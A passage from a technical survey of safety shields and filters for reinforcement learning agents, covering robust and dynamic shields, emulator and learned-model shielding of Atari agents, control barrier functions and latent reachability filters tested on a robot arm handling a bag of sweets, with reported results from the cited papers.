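At first there are no data, so a robust shield treats nearly every action as unsafe and falls back on allowing those closest to the safest one. It can't distinguish a risky action from an untried one. If the agent always followed the shield, it might never collect the data that would show a blocked action to be safe. The method therefore lets the agent's random exploratory moves, 5% of the total by default, bypass the shield. This helped the agent find better routes in two of the five test environments, but it also means the shield cannot prevent every failure during training.

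A cautious shield can also make an agent less safe. In one environment, an aircraft has to keep its distance from another plane that changes altitude at random. The shield's threshold was 5%, but the final policies failed in about 8% of episodes. The agent had found an imperfect route early and flown it often, which narrowed the ranges there and made the route look safer than alternatives with little data. The shield then kept the agent on that route. More frequent updates made this worse. The failure rate was 12.9% when the program updated the shield every 250 episodes and 7.0% when it did so every 2,000. In another environment, where the agent had to avoid falling into a gravity well, frequent updates made the final policy safer but reduced its reward. This shield also does not account for past risk, so the four-step problem remains.

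### Planning for every plausible model

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) collects the data before the agent starts learning. A program tries every action in every state of a simulator, between 10 and 20,000 times each, and works out the set of models whose probabilities are consistent with the results. The shield must keep the agent within the limit under every model in that set. The guarantee holds during and after training if the set contains the true model, which the method ensures with a chosen confidence (95% in the experiments).

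Their shield handles repeated risk with a budget. The agent starts with a failure budget equal to the limit. Before each move, it assigns a budget v(s′) to every state where it might land. The shield permits the move if the expected budget, under the least favourable model in the set 𝒫, is no more than the current budget y:

$$\max_{T \in \mathcal{P}} \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \le y$$

A failure state always needs a budget of 1. In the four-step example, a risky action therefore uses up the initial 0.1 and leaves nothing for later, while a cautious action passes the whole 0.1 on. In the two rooms, the agent has to divide its budget before the coin lands, for instance by assigning 1 to the left room and 0 to the right. The shield then has information about what the agent may do in both rooms, so it can allow every safe policy in this example. This does not contradict Heck and colleagues,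 because their shields use only the path the agent has taken.

Samples alone cannot prove that something never happens. A gust that never occurs in 1,000 tries may be impossible or merely rare. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore need to know either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability of any possible transition. If that minimum is 5%, about 150 tries without a gust are enough to rule gusts out with 99.9% confidence. If it is 0.1%, about 7,600 are needed.

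In the experiments, shields based on single best estimates often exceeded the limit when data were scarce, even though the agents earned high rewards. The robust shields stayed within the limit but allowed fewer actions until there were more data. With too few samples, the set of plausible models was sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. The evaluations used only 15 episodes for each of three training runs, too few to detect a small overrun, so the proof is stronger evidence of safety than the measurements.

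The method depends heavily on the simulator. If the simulated wind is gentler than the real wind, the true model may lie outside the set, in which case the guarantee no longer applies. Sampling the real system instead would be expensive, because testing one move beside a wall 20,000 times, with a 5% chance of a crash each time, would destroy about 1,000 drones.

### Learning which outcomes are possible

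The dynamic shield of Waga and colleagues starts without even a list of possible transitions. Its designers must specify what counts as a failure and divide the shield's observations into a finite number of categories. The method also assumes that the same action combined with the same environmental event always has the same result, so the shield must observe everything in the environment that affects the outcome, which on a drone would require a sensor that detects every gust.

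The learned model contains no probabilities, so once a gust has caused a move to end in a crash, the shield blocks that move in every situation the model treats as the same, however rare such gusts are. With enough experience, the drone would probably take the long way round, as it did with a threshold of zero.

The main difficulty is deciding which situations are the same. The standard algorithm merges two situations unless it finds a difference between them in the data. Early in training, there is little data, so it merges too many situations and blocks safe actions. The program by Waga and colleagues instead merges two situations only if the same sequence of events has followed both for a minimum number of steps.

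In a car-racing game, the shield reduced training episodes with undesired behaviour by about 77%. The benefit was smaller in a 5 × 5 grid shared with a second robot that moved at random. Undesired episodes fell from 6,996 to 5,623 on average, but the share of safe runs by the final controller also fell, from 80% to 73%. Waga and colleagues think the shield probably blocked some useful exploration along with the dangerous moves. They prove that the shield becomes safe only in the limit, provided the agent eventually tries every permitted action and episodes are long enough to cover every state.

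## Atari games: checking actions in an emulator or a learned model

The designers of the tank's and the drone's shields could list every state beforehand, but nobody can do that for a game on the Atari 2600, an early home console. Its 128 bytes of memory can hold 2^1024 different patterns, and each game's rules are embedded in machine code. An emulator, a program that imitates the console on a modern computer, makes the list unnecessary because it can save the current position, play a few moves, show the result and go back. It therefore meets Moerland and colleagues' definition of a model, and its predictions are exact because it runs the game itself.

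Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, used an emulator to shield agents that had already finished training. Before each move, their shield looks H steps ahead and permits an action a₀ only if some sequence of moves that starts with it stays safe throughout:

$$A_H(s) = \{a_0 \mid \exists\, a_1,\dots,a_{H-1} \text{ such that } s_1,\dots,s_H \text{ are all safe}\}$$

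One safe sequence is enough to permit an action, because the agent chooses every move and the same moves from the same position always have the same result. The paper's introduction describes a stricter rule that requires every continuation to be safe, but that rule would often block harmless actions, since the agent could nearly always do something unsafe afterwards. The agent takes the permitted action it scores highest. If no action passes, the shield allows the agent's original choice.

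### How often trained agents break simple rules

The emulator predicts what will happen, but somebody still has to define what counts as unsafe. Giacobbe and colleagues wrote 43 safety properties by hand for 30 or 31 games (they give both numbers). Some properties use the game's life counter or score. In *Boxing*, for example, an agent has been knocked out once it has lost 100 points. Others depend on the colours of particular pixels, and these took the most work and were the most prone to mistakes.

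The tests covered five model-free methods (DQN, A3C, Ape-X, IQN and Rainbow) in seven trained versions, some of which differed only in implementation. Each agent started from 30 positions, which the testers created by leaving the controls untouched for different lengths of time. Only 72 of the 301 pairings of agent and property had no violations across all 30 runs. The same 24 of the 43 properties were violated by every agent, and only four held for all agents. Three of those four are necessary to reach even a tenth of the human score.

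Agents with higher scores tended to be safer, with a correlation of 0.69, but some agents that stayed alive in difficult games broke simple rules. In *Assault*, a shooting game, the player loses a life if the gun overheats from firing too often, and every agent let it overheat. Shielded agents scored only slightly higher than unshielded ones, which Giacobbe and colleagues suggest is why training on reward had not eliminated the violations.

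### Three steps, fifteen steps and several hundred

Overheating is easy to prevent because the agent can still stop firing one frame before it happens. Giacobbe and colleagues call a property *shallow* if a safe course of action always existed at most 10 frames before the violation. A shield with three steps of lookahead fixed all the violations they considered simple. In detailed tests on DQN and IQN, they used five steps, and both agents fully satisfied the shallow properties without retraining.

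*Bowling* is much harder to shield. The throw that causes the ball to miss every pin happens hundreds of frames before the miss. A five-step shield detects the problem only when the ball is about to pass the pins and no action can help, so it allows the agent's chosen action. The agent still satisfies the paper's definition of bounded safety, which requires a safe sequence only if one exists. The five-step shield had no effect on many properties. DQN violated 26 of the 43 properties in every run, with or without the shield, and IQN violated 21.

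Looking further ahead quickly becomes impossible. An Atari agent has 18 possible actions at each step, so there are 18^H sequences of H steps:

| Steps ahead | Sequences | Time at a million sequences a second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5,832 | 0.006 seconds |
| 5 | about 1.9 million | 2 seconds |
| 10 | about 3.6 × 10¹² | 41 days |
| 15 | about 6.7 × 10¹⁸ | over 200,000 years |

These are worst cases. The shield first runs the agent's own policy forward and searches for alternatives only if that run ends in a violation. It also stores unsafe sequences from one step to the next. Most positions have an easy-to-find safe sequence, so the shield usually needs little computation. But if no safe sequence exists, the search has to rule out every possible sequence, and in *Bowling* it would have to do so over hundreds of frames.

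### Replacing the emulator with a learned model

Checking actions in an emulator also requires one to be available whenever the agent acts. A delivery robot, for example, can't save the state of a street, try a turn and then restore the saved state. *Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (He, León and Belardinelli, 2021) therefore proposed *latent shielding*, in which the shield uses a model that the agent has learned.

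Their agent was a version of Dreamer, which compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent state, and learns to predict the next latent state from the current one and an action. Dreamer already trains its policy on imagined runs. He and colleagues added an output that predicts whether a latent state is unsafe. Training this output required a signal at every step indicating whether a violation had occurred, but not a description of how the environment works.

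The shield simulates a few runs that begin with the proposed action and continue with the agent's own policy, plus some random variation. If the share of runs with a predicted violation exceeds a threshold, the shield tries other actions until it finds one that looks safe. If it finds none, the agent acts at random. Sampling the agent's likely moves takes much less computation than enumerating every action sequence, but it can miss a safe sequence that the agent would rarely try.

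He and colleagues tested the method on two small tasks rather than on Atari games. In one, an agent had to reach targets on a fixed grid, which it saw as an image, without entering red squares:

| Shield | Violations in training | Violations per test episode |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,306 | 2.25 |
| Learned model | 1,262 | 0.30 |
| Exact simulator | 0 | 0 |

The learned shield made the trained agent much safer, but it helped less during training, when its model was still poor. On grids that changed from episode to episode, test violations fell from 33.7 to 4.5 per episode, but training violations fell only from 15,309 to 14,018. In the other task, a car had to stop near a cliff edge while its controls stuck half the time. The car fell 0.18 times per test episode with the learned shield and 0.22 times with the exact simulator, a difference far smaller than the variation between episodes.

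A shield with an untrained model can block the exploration that would correct the model, as a robust shield with little data can. So He and colleagues left the shield off for the first 10 episodes on the grid, used it in every third episode and then every second, and kept it on in every episode after the 30th. Agents trained this way consistently earned more reward over the first 100 episodes than agents shielded from the start.

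The agent trained with the exact shield also learned a world model, but its model predicted future images less accurately than that of the agent with the learned shield. He et al. suggest that the agent with the exact shield may have found unsafe squares hard to represent because it had never entered one.

### Adding a critic to short imagined runs

Latent shielding looked only two steps ahead on the grid and six at the cliff. Longer imagined runs become unreliable because prediction errors compound. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) keeps the runs short and adds a safety critic, a learned estimate of later violations, at the end of each. The paper gives the example of a robot near a conveyor belt that would carry it into a vat of acid. Two steps of lookahead don't reveal the danger, but a critic can predict violations from the belt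 itself once it has been trained on where the belt leads.

Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, developed the method further and tested it on five Atari games. Their agent has two policies, a *task policy* trained to earn reward and a *backup policy* trained only to avoid violations. At each step, the shield works as follows:

1. The task policy proposes an action.
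2. The world model imagines m runs of H steps. Each begins with that action and continues with the task policy.
3. A program calculates the cost of each run τ from the predicted violations and the critics' estimates for the final state:

$$\text{cost}(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{H-1} \gamma^{t-1}\hat{c}_t + \min\{v_1(\hat{s}_H),\, v_2(\hat{s}_H)\}$$

4. A run counts as safe if its cost is below γ^(T−1)C, where T is the full horizon and C is the cost of a violation.
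5. If the share of safe runs is at least 1 − Δ + ε, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise the backup policy chooses.

Here ĉ is the predicted cost at each step, and v₁ and v₂ are two critics. The program uses the lower of their estimates to avoid excessive caution. The discount γ gives later violations slightly less weight, so a violation at step T has a discounted cost of γ^(T−1)C, and any earlier violation has a higher one. Δ is the acceptable probability of a violation within the horizon, and ε is a margin for errors in the estimate.

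In the experiments, H was 15, T was 30 (about two seconds of play), m was 512, Δ was 0.1 and ε was 0.09. At least 99% of the imagined runs therefore had to be safe, so six unsafe runs out of 512 were enough to reject an action. Enumerating all sequences of 15 moves would have taken 6.7 × 10¹⁸ runs.

### What the probabilistic bound requires

Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the estimated probability of staying safe is within ε of the true one, except with probability δ, if the number of imagined runs satisfies

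$$m \ge \frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

The formula requires four times as many runs with a learned model as with an exact one. For ε = 0.09 and δ = 0.05, that is 911 runs instead of 228. With a learned model and the same ε, the 512 runs used in the experiments give a δ of about 0.25. Only errors that make an action look too safe are dangerous, and counting just those halves δ to about 0.13.

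More computing can provide more runs, but the theorem also requires an accurate model. In every state, the learned distribution over next states may differ from the true one by at most ε/n in total variation (the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any event), where n is the number of steps the guarantee covers. With ε = 0.09 and n = 30, the permitted difference is 0.003. A model that missed a 1-in-100 slip in even one state would fail this condition, and increasing the number of imagined runs beyond 512 would not reveal the slip.

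Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that the assumption is strong, and suggest that in practice it may need to hold only in states that matter for safety. For small tasks, they calculate how many observations are enough to satisfy it. For Atari games, they argue only that Dreamer's training pushes its predictions toward satisfying it. Checking beyond the 15 imagined steps also depends on accurate critics, which the bound on the number of runs does not ensure. Even when the estimate is correct, the method allows up to a 10% chance of a violation at each check, so risks can accumulate, as in the drone's four-step example.

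### Violations during training

In the first of the two 2023 papers, Goodall and Belardinelli trained agents on two games for 40 million frames. The shield reduced violations from 11,726 to 8,579 in *Assault* and from 15,697 to 4,889 in *Seaquest*. The second paper used a newer version of Dreamer and the same number of frames, or 10 million moves. Goodall and Belardinelli compared the shielded agent with the same agent without a shield, with one that had a penalty for violations built into its training objective, and with two model-free agents. Their totals give these rates per 1,000 moves:

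| Game | Dreamer | Dreamer with penalty | Dreamer with shield | IQN | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Assault* | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| *Double Dunk* | 87.7 | 35.9 | 6.6 | 18.8 | did not converge |
| *Enduro* | 16.8 | 17.4 | 13.2 | 12.9 | 10.8 |
| *Kung-Fu Master* | 42.7 | 56.8 | 1.1 | 28.5 | 61.3 |
| *Seaquest* | 7.4 | 6.5 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 6.7 |

The shield reduced Dreamer's violations in every game, with reductions ranging from 21% in *Enduro* to 97% in *Kung-Fu Master*. In *Enduro*, a racing game, both model-free agents still crashed less often than the shielded one, and Goodall and Belardinelli could not explain why. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little. The scores were especially erratic. In *Seaquest*, the shield lowered the best score from 11,400 to 7,040 in the first paper and raised it from 4,860 to 145,550 in the second, though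 the two papers used different safety rules for that game.

In Atari games, avoiding violations often helps the score. In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) moved to Safety Gym, a set of simulated driving tasks in which the quickest route to a goal may cross a hazard. With the original method, the robot made little progress on these tasks because the task policy kept steering towards the hazard and the backup policy kept braking. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore penalised the task policy for expected violations, so that it would learn to propose safer routes.

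On the easiest task, agents trained with three versions of this penalty averaged between 9,354 and 13,937 violations across five training runs, compared with 24,996 for an unshielded Dreamer agent with its own penalty. The shielded agents learned more slowly. On a harder task, they had about 40% fewer violations than the unshielded agent but earned at most about two-thirds of its reward. With ten times as much training on the easiest task, the version with the simplest penalty became unstable. The paper also extends the probabilistic bound to continuous states, but again assumes that the model is nearly correct everywhere.

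### Keeping the guarantee out of the learned model

An emulator correctly predicts when the gun will overheat, so a shield built on one works from the first move, however badly the agent plays. A learned model has to be trained on examples of danger, and He et al. call visiting unsafe states a necessary sacrifice unless the model can be trained beforehand. Even with a shield, the agent in *Kung-Fu Master* committed 10,936 violations. The agent's policy and its shield also use the same model, so if the model wrongly predicts that a pit is solid ground, the policy may learn to cross the pit and the shield won't block the move.

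One way to avoid these losses is to use the learned model only to choose among actions that another model has already shown to be safe. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, did this with Dyna-Q, a form of Q-learning that also learns a model and practises on simulated moves. Their shield's safety guarantee depends only on a conservative model and a fallback controller, both of which the designers must supply. An error in the learned model can therefore make the robot take a detour but cannot cause a collision.

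The shield checks whether the agent's preferred moves would stay safe for the next N steps. If not, a program copies the part of the Q-table that covers nearby states and updates the copy by simulating moves in those states, with the shield correcting every unsafe move. The agent picks its next move from the updated copy, and the shield checks that move too. The original table doesn't change, so the agent can return to its old route if an obstacle disappears.

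Jin and colleagues trained an agent on a small grid and then blocked its usual path. Without a shield, the agent hit the new obstacle. With a shield that only stopped it before each collision, it got stuck permanently. With the new shield and N = 0, it moved in a loop, but with N = 1 it found another way to the goal. Its routes from six starting cells averaged 6.2% longer than the shortest possible. Setting N to 2 reduced this to 4.6% but raised the computing time per move from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds.

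In a second maze, a gate on the usual path was closed until the third step. The simple stopping shield did best there, because the agent waited at the gate and then drove through. If the gate had stayed closed, the agent would have waited indefinitely.

The conservative model becomes restrictive when obstacles can move. Jin and colleagues calculate that by the third predicted step, an obstacle that can move one cell per step could be in any of up to 25 cells. Their grids had 36 or 49 cells, so a shield that had to keep the robot out of all 25 would leave it very little room.

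## A robot arm and an open bag: reachability in a learned model

If a robot arm yanks an open bag of sweets upwards by its closed end, the sweets will spill no matter what the arm does next, even though they are all still in the bag for a moment. The shields described so far are hard to apply here. Nobody can list the states of a soft bag, no emulator can save and restore it, and the arm can move in infinitely many ways rather than 18. Control engineers use *safety filters* for continuous motion, and since 2025 researchers have run one kind of filter inside a model learned from camera images.

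### Reachability and a car that cannot brake

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* does for continuous states what the tank's program did for whole litres. It finds every state from which failure is unavoidable. In discrete time, it consists of one equation:

$$V(s) = \min\{\ell(s),\; \max_{a} V(f(s,a))\}$$

Here s is the state, the maximum is over the available actions a, and f is the world model, which gives the state f(s, a) that follows action a. The *margin function* ℓ(s) is negative in failure states and positive elsewhere, and is often the distance to the nearest failure. The *value function* V(s) is the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from s onwards. If V(s) is negative, failure has already happened or is bound to happen. The states where V(s) is not negative form the safe set.

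According to the equation, the worst moment is either now or later, and if it is later, the agent can choose the action that makes it least bad. The minimum always keeps the worst moment, so later events cannot make up for a failure as they can in a Q-function.

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) test their method on a simulated car before moving to the bag. The car always drives at 1 m/s and can turn at up to 1.25 radians per second, so its tightest turn has a radius of 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8 m. It has to avoid a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m.

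Suppose the car is heading straight for the centre of the obstacle, d metres away, and begins its tightest turn. The centre of the turning circle is 0.8 m to the side of the car. The distance from there to the centre of the obstacle is the hypotenuse of a right-angled triangle with sides d and 0.8. The car misses the obstacle if this distance is at least the sum of the two radii, 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 m:

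$$\sqrt{d^2 + 0.8^2} \ge 1.3 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d \ge \sqrt{1.3^2 - 0.8^2} \approx 1.02$$

In continuous time, a car heading straight for the obstacle therefore has to start turning by about 1.02 m from the centre, or 0.52 m from the edge. Any closer, and it can no longer avoid a collision, even though it hasn't hit anything yet. For a head-on car at distance d from the centre, V is √(d² + 0.8²) − 1.3, while ℓ is the distance to the edge. At 1.5 m from the centre, V is 0.4, so the car can still pass with 40 cm to spare. At 0.6 m, ℓ is still 0.1, but V is −0.3 because even the tightest turn would take the car 30 cm into the obstacle.

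A filter based on V lets any controller drive as long as V stays positive, and otherwise takes the action that leads to the highest V. A program can compute V for this car on a grid of positions and headings, though such grids become unmanageable with more dimensions. A learner can also estimate V from experience without a model.

### Planning a way back

The *predictive safety filter* avoids computing V for every state. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, have the filter search for an escape route at each step:

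$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_L - u_0\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i),\;\; x_i \in X,\;\; x_N \in S$$

The learner proposes the action u_L. The filter looks for a plan of N actions that keeps every predicted state x_i within the permitted set X and ends in S, a small set of states already known to be safe. If such a plan can begin with u_L, the filter executes u_L. Otherwise it executes the action closest to u_L that can begin such a plan. If no such plan of N actions exists, the filter can still follow the rest of its previous plan, which leads to S, where a simple controller takes over.

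Wabersich and Zeilinger tested this on a simulated pendulum. The learner had to swing it from hanging down to upright, at 180°, without passing 185°. S contained the states within 30° of the bottom with a speed of at most 30° per second, where the motor could switch off. The filter started with a model fitted to a little data from around the bottom, and updated the model after each episode. After eight episodes, the pendulum reached the top without having broken any limits, while the same learner without the filter did break them.

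To allow for model errors, the filter tightens the limits at each step of the plan. With the pendulum's settings, they are about 38% tighter by the 20th step. The plan must also avoid states where the model is too uncertain. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that the system then stays safe with a chosen probability if the model's error is small enough and a plan exists at the start. Their theorem doesn't specify how small the error must be, and they chose the pendulum's settings by simulation. In *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021), they acknowledge that even minor deviations from the model can make the filter fail, and add a second planning problem that always has a solution and steers the system back.

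### Limiting the approach to the edge

A *control barrier function* h is at least zero in a safe set and negative outside it. From every state s in the set, some action must satisfy

$$h(f(s,a)) \ge \lambda\, h(s)$$

where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9, the system can use up at most a tenth of its remaining margin in one step. The filter therefore slows the approach to the edge, while a reachability filter waits until the last moment and then takes over.

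*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) points out that a valid h is difficult to find. Distance to the obstacle is not a valid h for the car, because 10 cm from the edge the distance is positive but no turn can keep it from reaching zero. The value function V would work, because by the reachability equation V(s) is never higher than the V of the best next state, so some action always satisfies the condition.

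| Filter | Prepared beforehand | Checked at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | V for every state | Does V stay positive? |
| Predictive safety filter | A small known safe set | Does a plan lead back to it? |
| Control barrier function | A valid function h | Does h fall too fast? |

The pendulum reveals another difficulty, which Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding*, set out to solve. The motor changes the pendulum's speed in one step but its angle only in the next. A filter that looks one step ahead therefore has no influence over the angle it is supposed to limit. Their method, RAMPS, looks up to five steps ahead. It learns a linear model and an upper bound on the model's error, and requires that

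$$h(z_j) \ge \lambda^j h(z_0) + E_j$$

at each predicted step j where the actions can affect h. Here z₀ is the current state, z_j is the predicted state after j steps, and E_j is the most that errors could have added up to by then. RAMPS executes the permitted action closest to the learner's choice.

In training, a simulated hopping robot with RAMPS broke its safety limits 49 times on average, compared with 620 to 703 times for three methods that build the safety limit into the learning objective. A humanoid with 348 state variables averaged 11 violations with RAMPS and 172 to 319 with the other methods. Some of the humanoid's improvement came from the learning algorithm, SAC. When Ambadkar and colleagues used RAMPS with PPO instead, the humanoid averaged 137 violations with one version of the model and 154 with another. Removing E_j led to continual violations.

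The guarantee is weaker than these results. It applies only if a permitted plan exists at every step, and one existed at more than 98% of steps. The chance of an error above the bound also adds up over the steps, so if the bound covers 99% of errors, the formula guarantees nothing after 100 steps.

### Reachability from camera images

These filters need a state made up of measured quantities, such as an angle, and a formula for failure. A camera can't see where the sweets are inside a bag, and a formula for spilling would be extremely hard to write. Nakamura and colleagues therefore built a *latent safety filter*, in which every part is learned:

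1. **World model.** As in Dreamer, an encoder produces a latent state z, here from camera images and the arm's own position readings, and a transition model predicts the next one, z′.
2. **Failure classifier.** People label recorded images as failures or not, and a small network learns a margin ℓ(z) from the labels. It recognises a spill only once the spill is visible.
3. **Value function.** Reinforcement learning estimates V(z) and trains a *safety policy* that tries to keep V as high as possible. This happens entirely in imagined runs that start from recorded images, so the robot causes no further spills.
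4. **Override rule.** The filter predicts the z′ that would follow the proposed action. If V(z′) is above a threshold ε, the robot takes the action. Otherwise the safety policy takes over.

The value function follows the same equation as before, with an average over the outcomes the model considers possible:

$$V(z) = \min\left\{\ell(z),\; \max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}\left[V(z')\right]\right\}$$

The average can hide a rare spill among many good outcomes. Nakamura and colleagues mention using the worst of several samples instead. They also add a discount γ so that learning converges:

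$$V(z) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\left\{\ell(z),\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[V(z')]\right\}$$

Discounting can make a state where failure is unavoidable look slightly safe. With γ = 0.9, a current margin of 1 and a best next value of −0.1, V is +0.01. The threshold on the real arm was 0.3 rather than zero, leaving some room for such errors.

### From the simulated car to the bag of sweets

Nakamura and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated car. They trained the world model on 2,000 runs of random driving, recorded as images and headings, then compared the sign of the learned V with the exact answer from a grid. The latent filter's F1 score, which measures how well a classifier balances its two kinds of error and has a maximum of 1, was 0.984. A reinforcement-learning filter given the car's true position scored 0.987. The latent filter wrongly classed 0.3% of all states as safe and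 2.1% as unsafe. From 250 starting states where escape was possible, its safety policy avoided the obstacle 240 times, compared with 246 for the filter with the true position.

In a second simulation, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. In one recorded run, V turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen. Over 50 trials, the filter reduced failures from 36% to 20%. At its strictest setting, a risk-based safety critic that used the same world model reduced them to 22% but left 70% of the trials unfinished.

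For the bag of Skittles, the team recorded 1,300 runs on a real arm: 1,000 of random movement, 150 of lifting the bag without a spill and 150 of spilling it. When a person steered the arm by remote control, the filter overrode attempts to pull the bag up sharply by its closed end, slowed side-to-side movements, and did not interfere when the person lifted the bag by its open end.

The 63.6% fall in failures comes from trials on this arm with an imitation-learned policy, trained to copy human demonstrations. Nakamura and colleagues deliberately made this policy unsafe by using demonstrations in which people lifted the bag by its closed end while the opening was sealed, so nothing could fall out. With an open bag, the policy spilled sweets in about 73% of 15 runs without the filter (11 runs) and about 26% with it (4 runs). Three of those four spills were of a single sweet. A drop this large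 is unlikely to be luck, but 15 runs are too few to establish the true rate. A second policy, trained on good demonstrations, spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

The same filter worked for a remote operator and for both policies because it has its own world model and doesn't depend on how the controller chooses actions. The 150 deliberate spills were necessary because this world model, like the one in latent shielding, needs examples of failure. Nakamura and colleagues claim no formal guarantee, since the world model, the classifier and the value function can each be wrong.

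Switching abruptly to the safety policy can also disrupt the task. Nakamura (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, showed that value functions learned this way don't work as barrier functions, even though exact ones can. A modified training method allowed smooth corrections and doubled the task completion rate compared with switching.

### Imagined escapes in unfamiliar situations

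Nakamura and colleagues also tried the filter on bags it had not been trained on. It prevented spills from green and purple Skittles bags and from a red one on a black tablecloth, but not from bags of classic or peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. The researchers suspect that the encoder represented the new bags as similar to the training bags, but the transition model had no data on how a stiffer bag moves.

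A model can also wrongly predict that an unsafe action ends safely. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a world model on recordings in which a car never entered a certain forbidden rectangle. When they used the model to predict what would happen if the car drove into the rectangle, the car "teleported" to a safe place in the next predicted image. Nothing in the training data supported this prediction, but the model had learned to produce images like those in the data, which showed safe cars.

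The reachability equation makes such errors more dangerous because it takes the maximum over actions. If the model wrongly predicts a safe outcome for just one action, the state counts as safe, and the safety policy learns to choose that action. Missing data can also make a filter too cautious. When Nakamura and colleagues removed all right turns from the car's training data, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle.

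Seo and colleagues' solution is to treat unfamiliar transitions as failures. They train several networks to predict the next latent state and measure how much the predictions disagree, after subtracting the randomness that the networks themselves expect. With u for this disagreement, the new margin is

$$\tilde{\ell}(z,u) = \min\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\}$$

where κ is a positive scaling factor. The margin is negative if the classifier detects a failure or if u exceeds the threshold ε. Reachability then finds the states from which the robot can't avoid ending up in one or the other, so the filter acts before the robot reaches unfamiliar territory.

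*Conformal prediction* sets ε using recordings kept out of training. This limits how often the filter mistakes familiar transitions for unfamiliar ones, but not how often it misses unfamiliar ones, because by definition there are no recordings of those. In a test with the car, where the training data contained no failures, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states. Raising ε by 0.3 reduced this to 43%.

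In a simulated task, an arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top block on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues ran 1,000 trials for each filter:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Plain latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| With disagreement only | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| With disagreement and randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

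The plain filter prevented about a quarter of the failures. The filter that also avoided unfamiliar transitions prevented about half, but it overrode five times as many actions. Including randomness in the measure reduced failures slightly further but left more than a quarter of the trials unfinished.

The team also tested the filter on a real arm playing *Jenga*. They first recorded 720 runs, 90 of which ended in a collapse. They then replayed 50 action sequences that had brought the tower down, and the new filter prevented more collapses than the plain one. Seo and colleagues caution that the networks may agree on a wrong prediction even in familiar situations.

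### Changing the definition of failure

Latent filters also use a fixed definition of failure. An arm that sweeps objects across a table may have to keep them out of different areas on different days. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user specify the outcome to avoid by giving the filter an image of it. The filter measures how similar the current latent state is to that image, and its value function takes the image as an additional input. During training, any recorded image can serve as the forbidden outcome.

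For the simulated car, AnySafe had an F1 score of 0.971 across 50 forbidden positions, while a filter trained for a single position scored 0.980 on that position. AnySafe's safety policy kept the car safe from 92.4% of the starting states, compared with 90.8% for the single-position filter. On a real robot arm, Agrawal and colleagues replayed 30 sweeping movements that would have brought objects close to a forbidden area. They report that objects came too close less than 2% of the time, and that AnySafe did better than a set of three filters trained for fixed areas.

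AnySafe makes the rule adjustable but doesn't make the predictions more reliable. A user can forbid only outcomes that resemble images from the world model's training data, so a picture of a spill wouldn't help if that data contained no spills.

### What the encoder leaves out

A filter can also fail because the encoder has discarded the relevant information. If a safe situation and a dangerous one produce the same latent state, the filter has to treat them alike. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures how many safe transitions a filter must block as a result. It sorts recorded transitions into groups with similar latent states and actions. If a group contains 90 safe transitions and 10 dangerous ones, a filter that makes one decision per group can block the dangerous ones only by blocking all 100. To accept nothing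 dangerous, such a filter must block at least the share of all safe transitions that fall into mixed groups.

Mootz and colleagues compared three ways of using safety labels in a simulated navigation task: to train a classifier on top of a finished world model, to train the world model itself, or to train a separate encoder beside it. With the separate encoder, the filter blocked the fewest safe actions and the robot reached the most goals. A world model's encoder learns to keep whatever helps predict the next latent state, which may not include what matters for safety.

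They also use conformal prediction to limit how often a filter accepts a dangerous action. A 1% limit requires at least 99 recorded dangerous actions not used in training. The limit holds only if the dangers the robot meets later come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, so it would not hold for a filter calibrated on Skittles and then used on M&M's.

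## Exploring terrain that may offer no way back

A Mars rover needs a rule for entering unknown ground only when it will probably be able to get out again. It can't supply the recorded dangers that the method of Mootz and colleagues needs, because it would be stuck permanently in the first crater it couldn't climb out of. It also can't avoid everything unfamiliar, as the filter of Seo and colleagues does, because its job is to explore.

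### Going only where a return is likely

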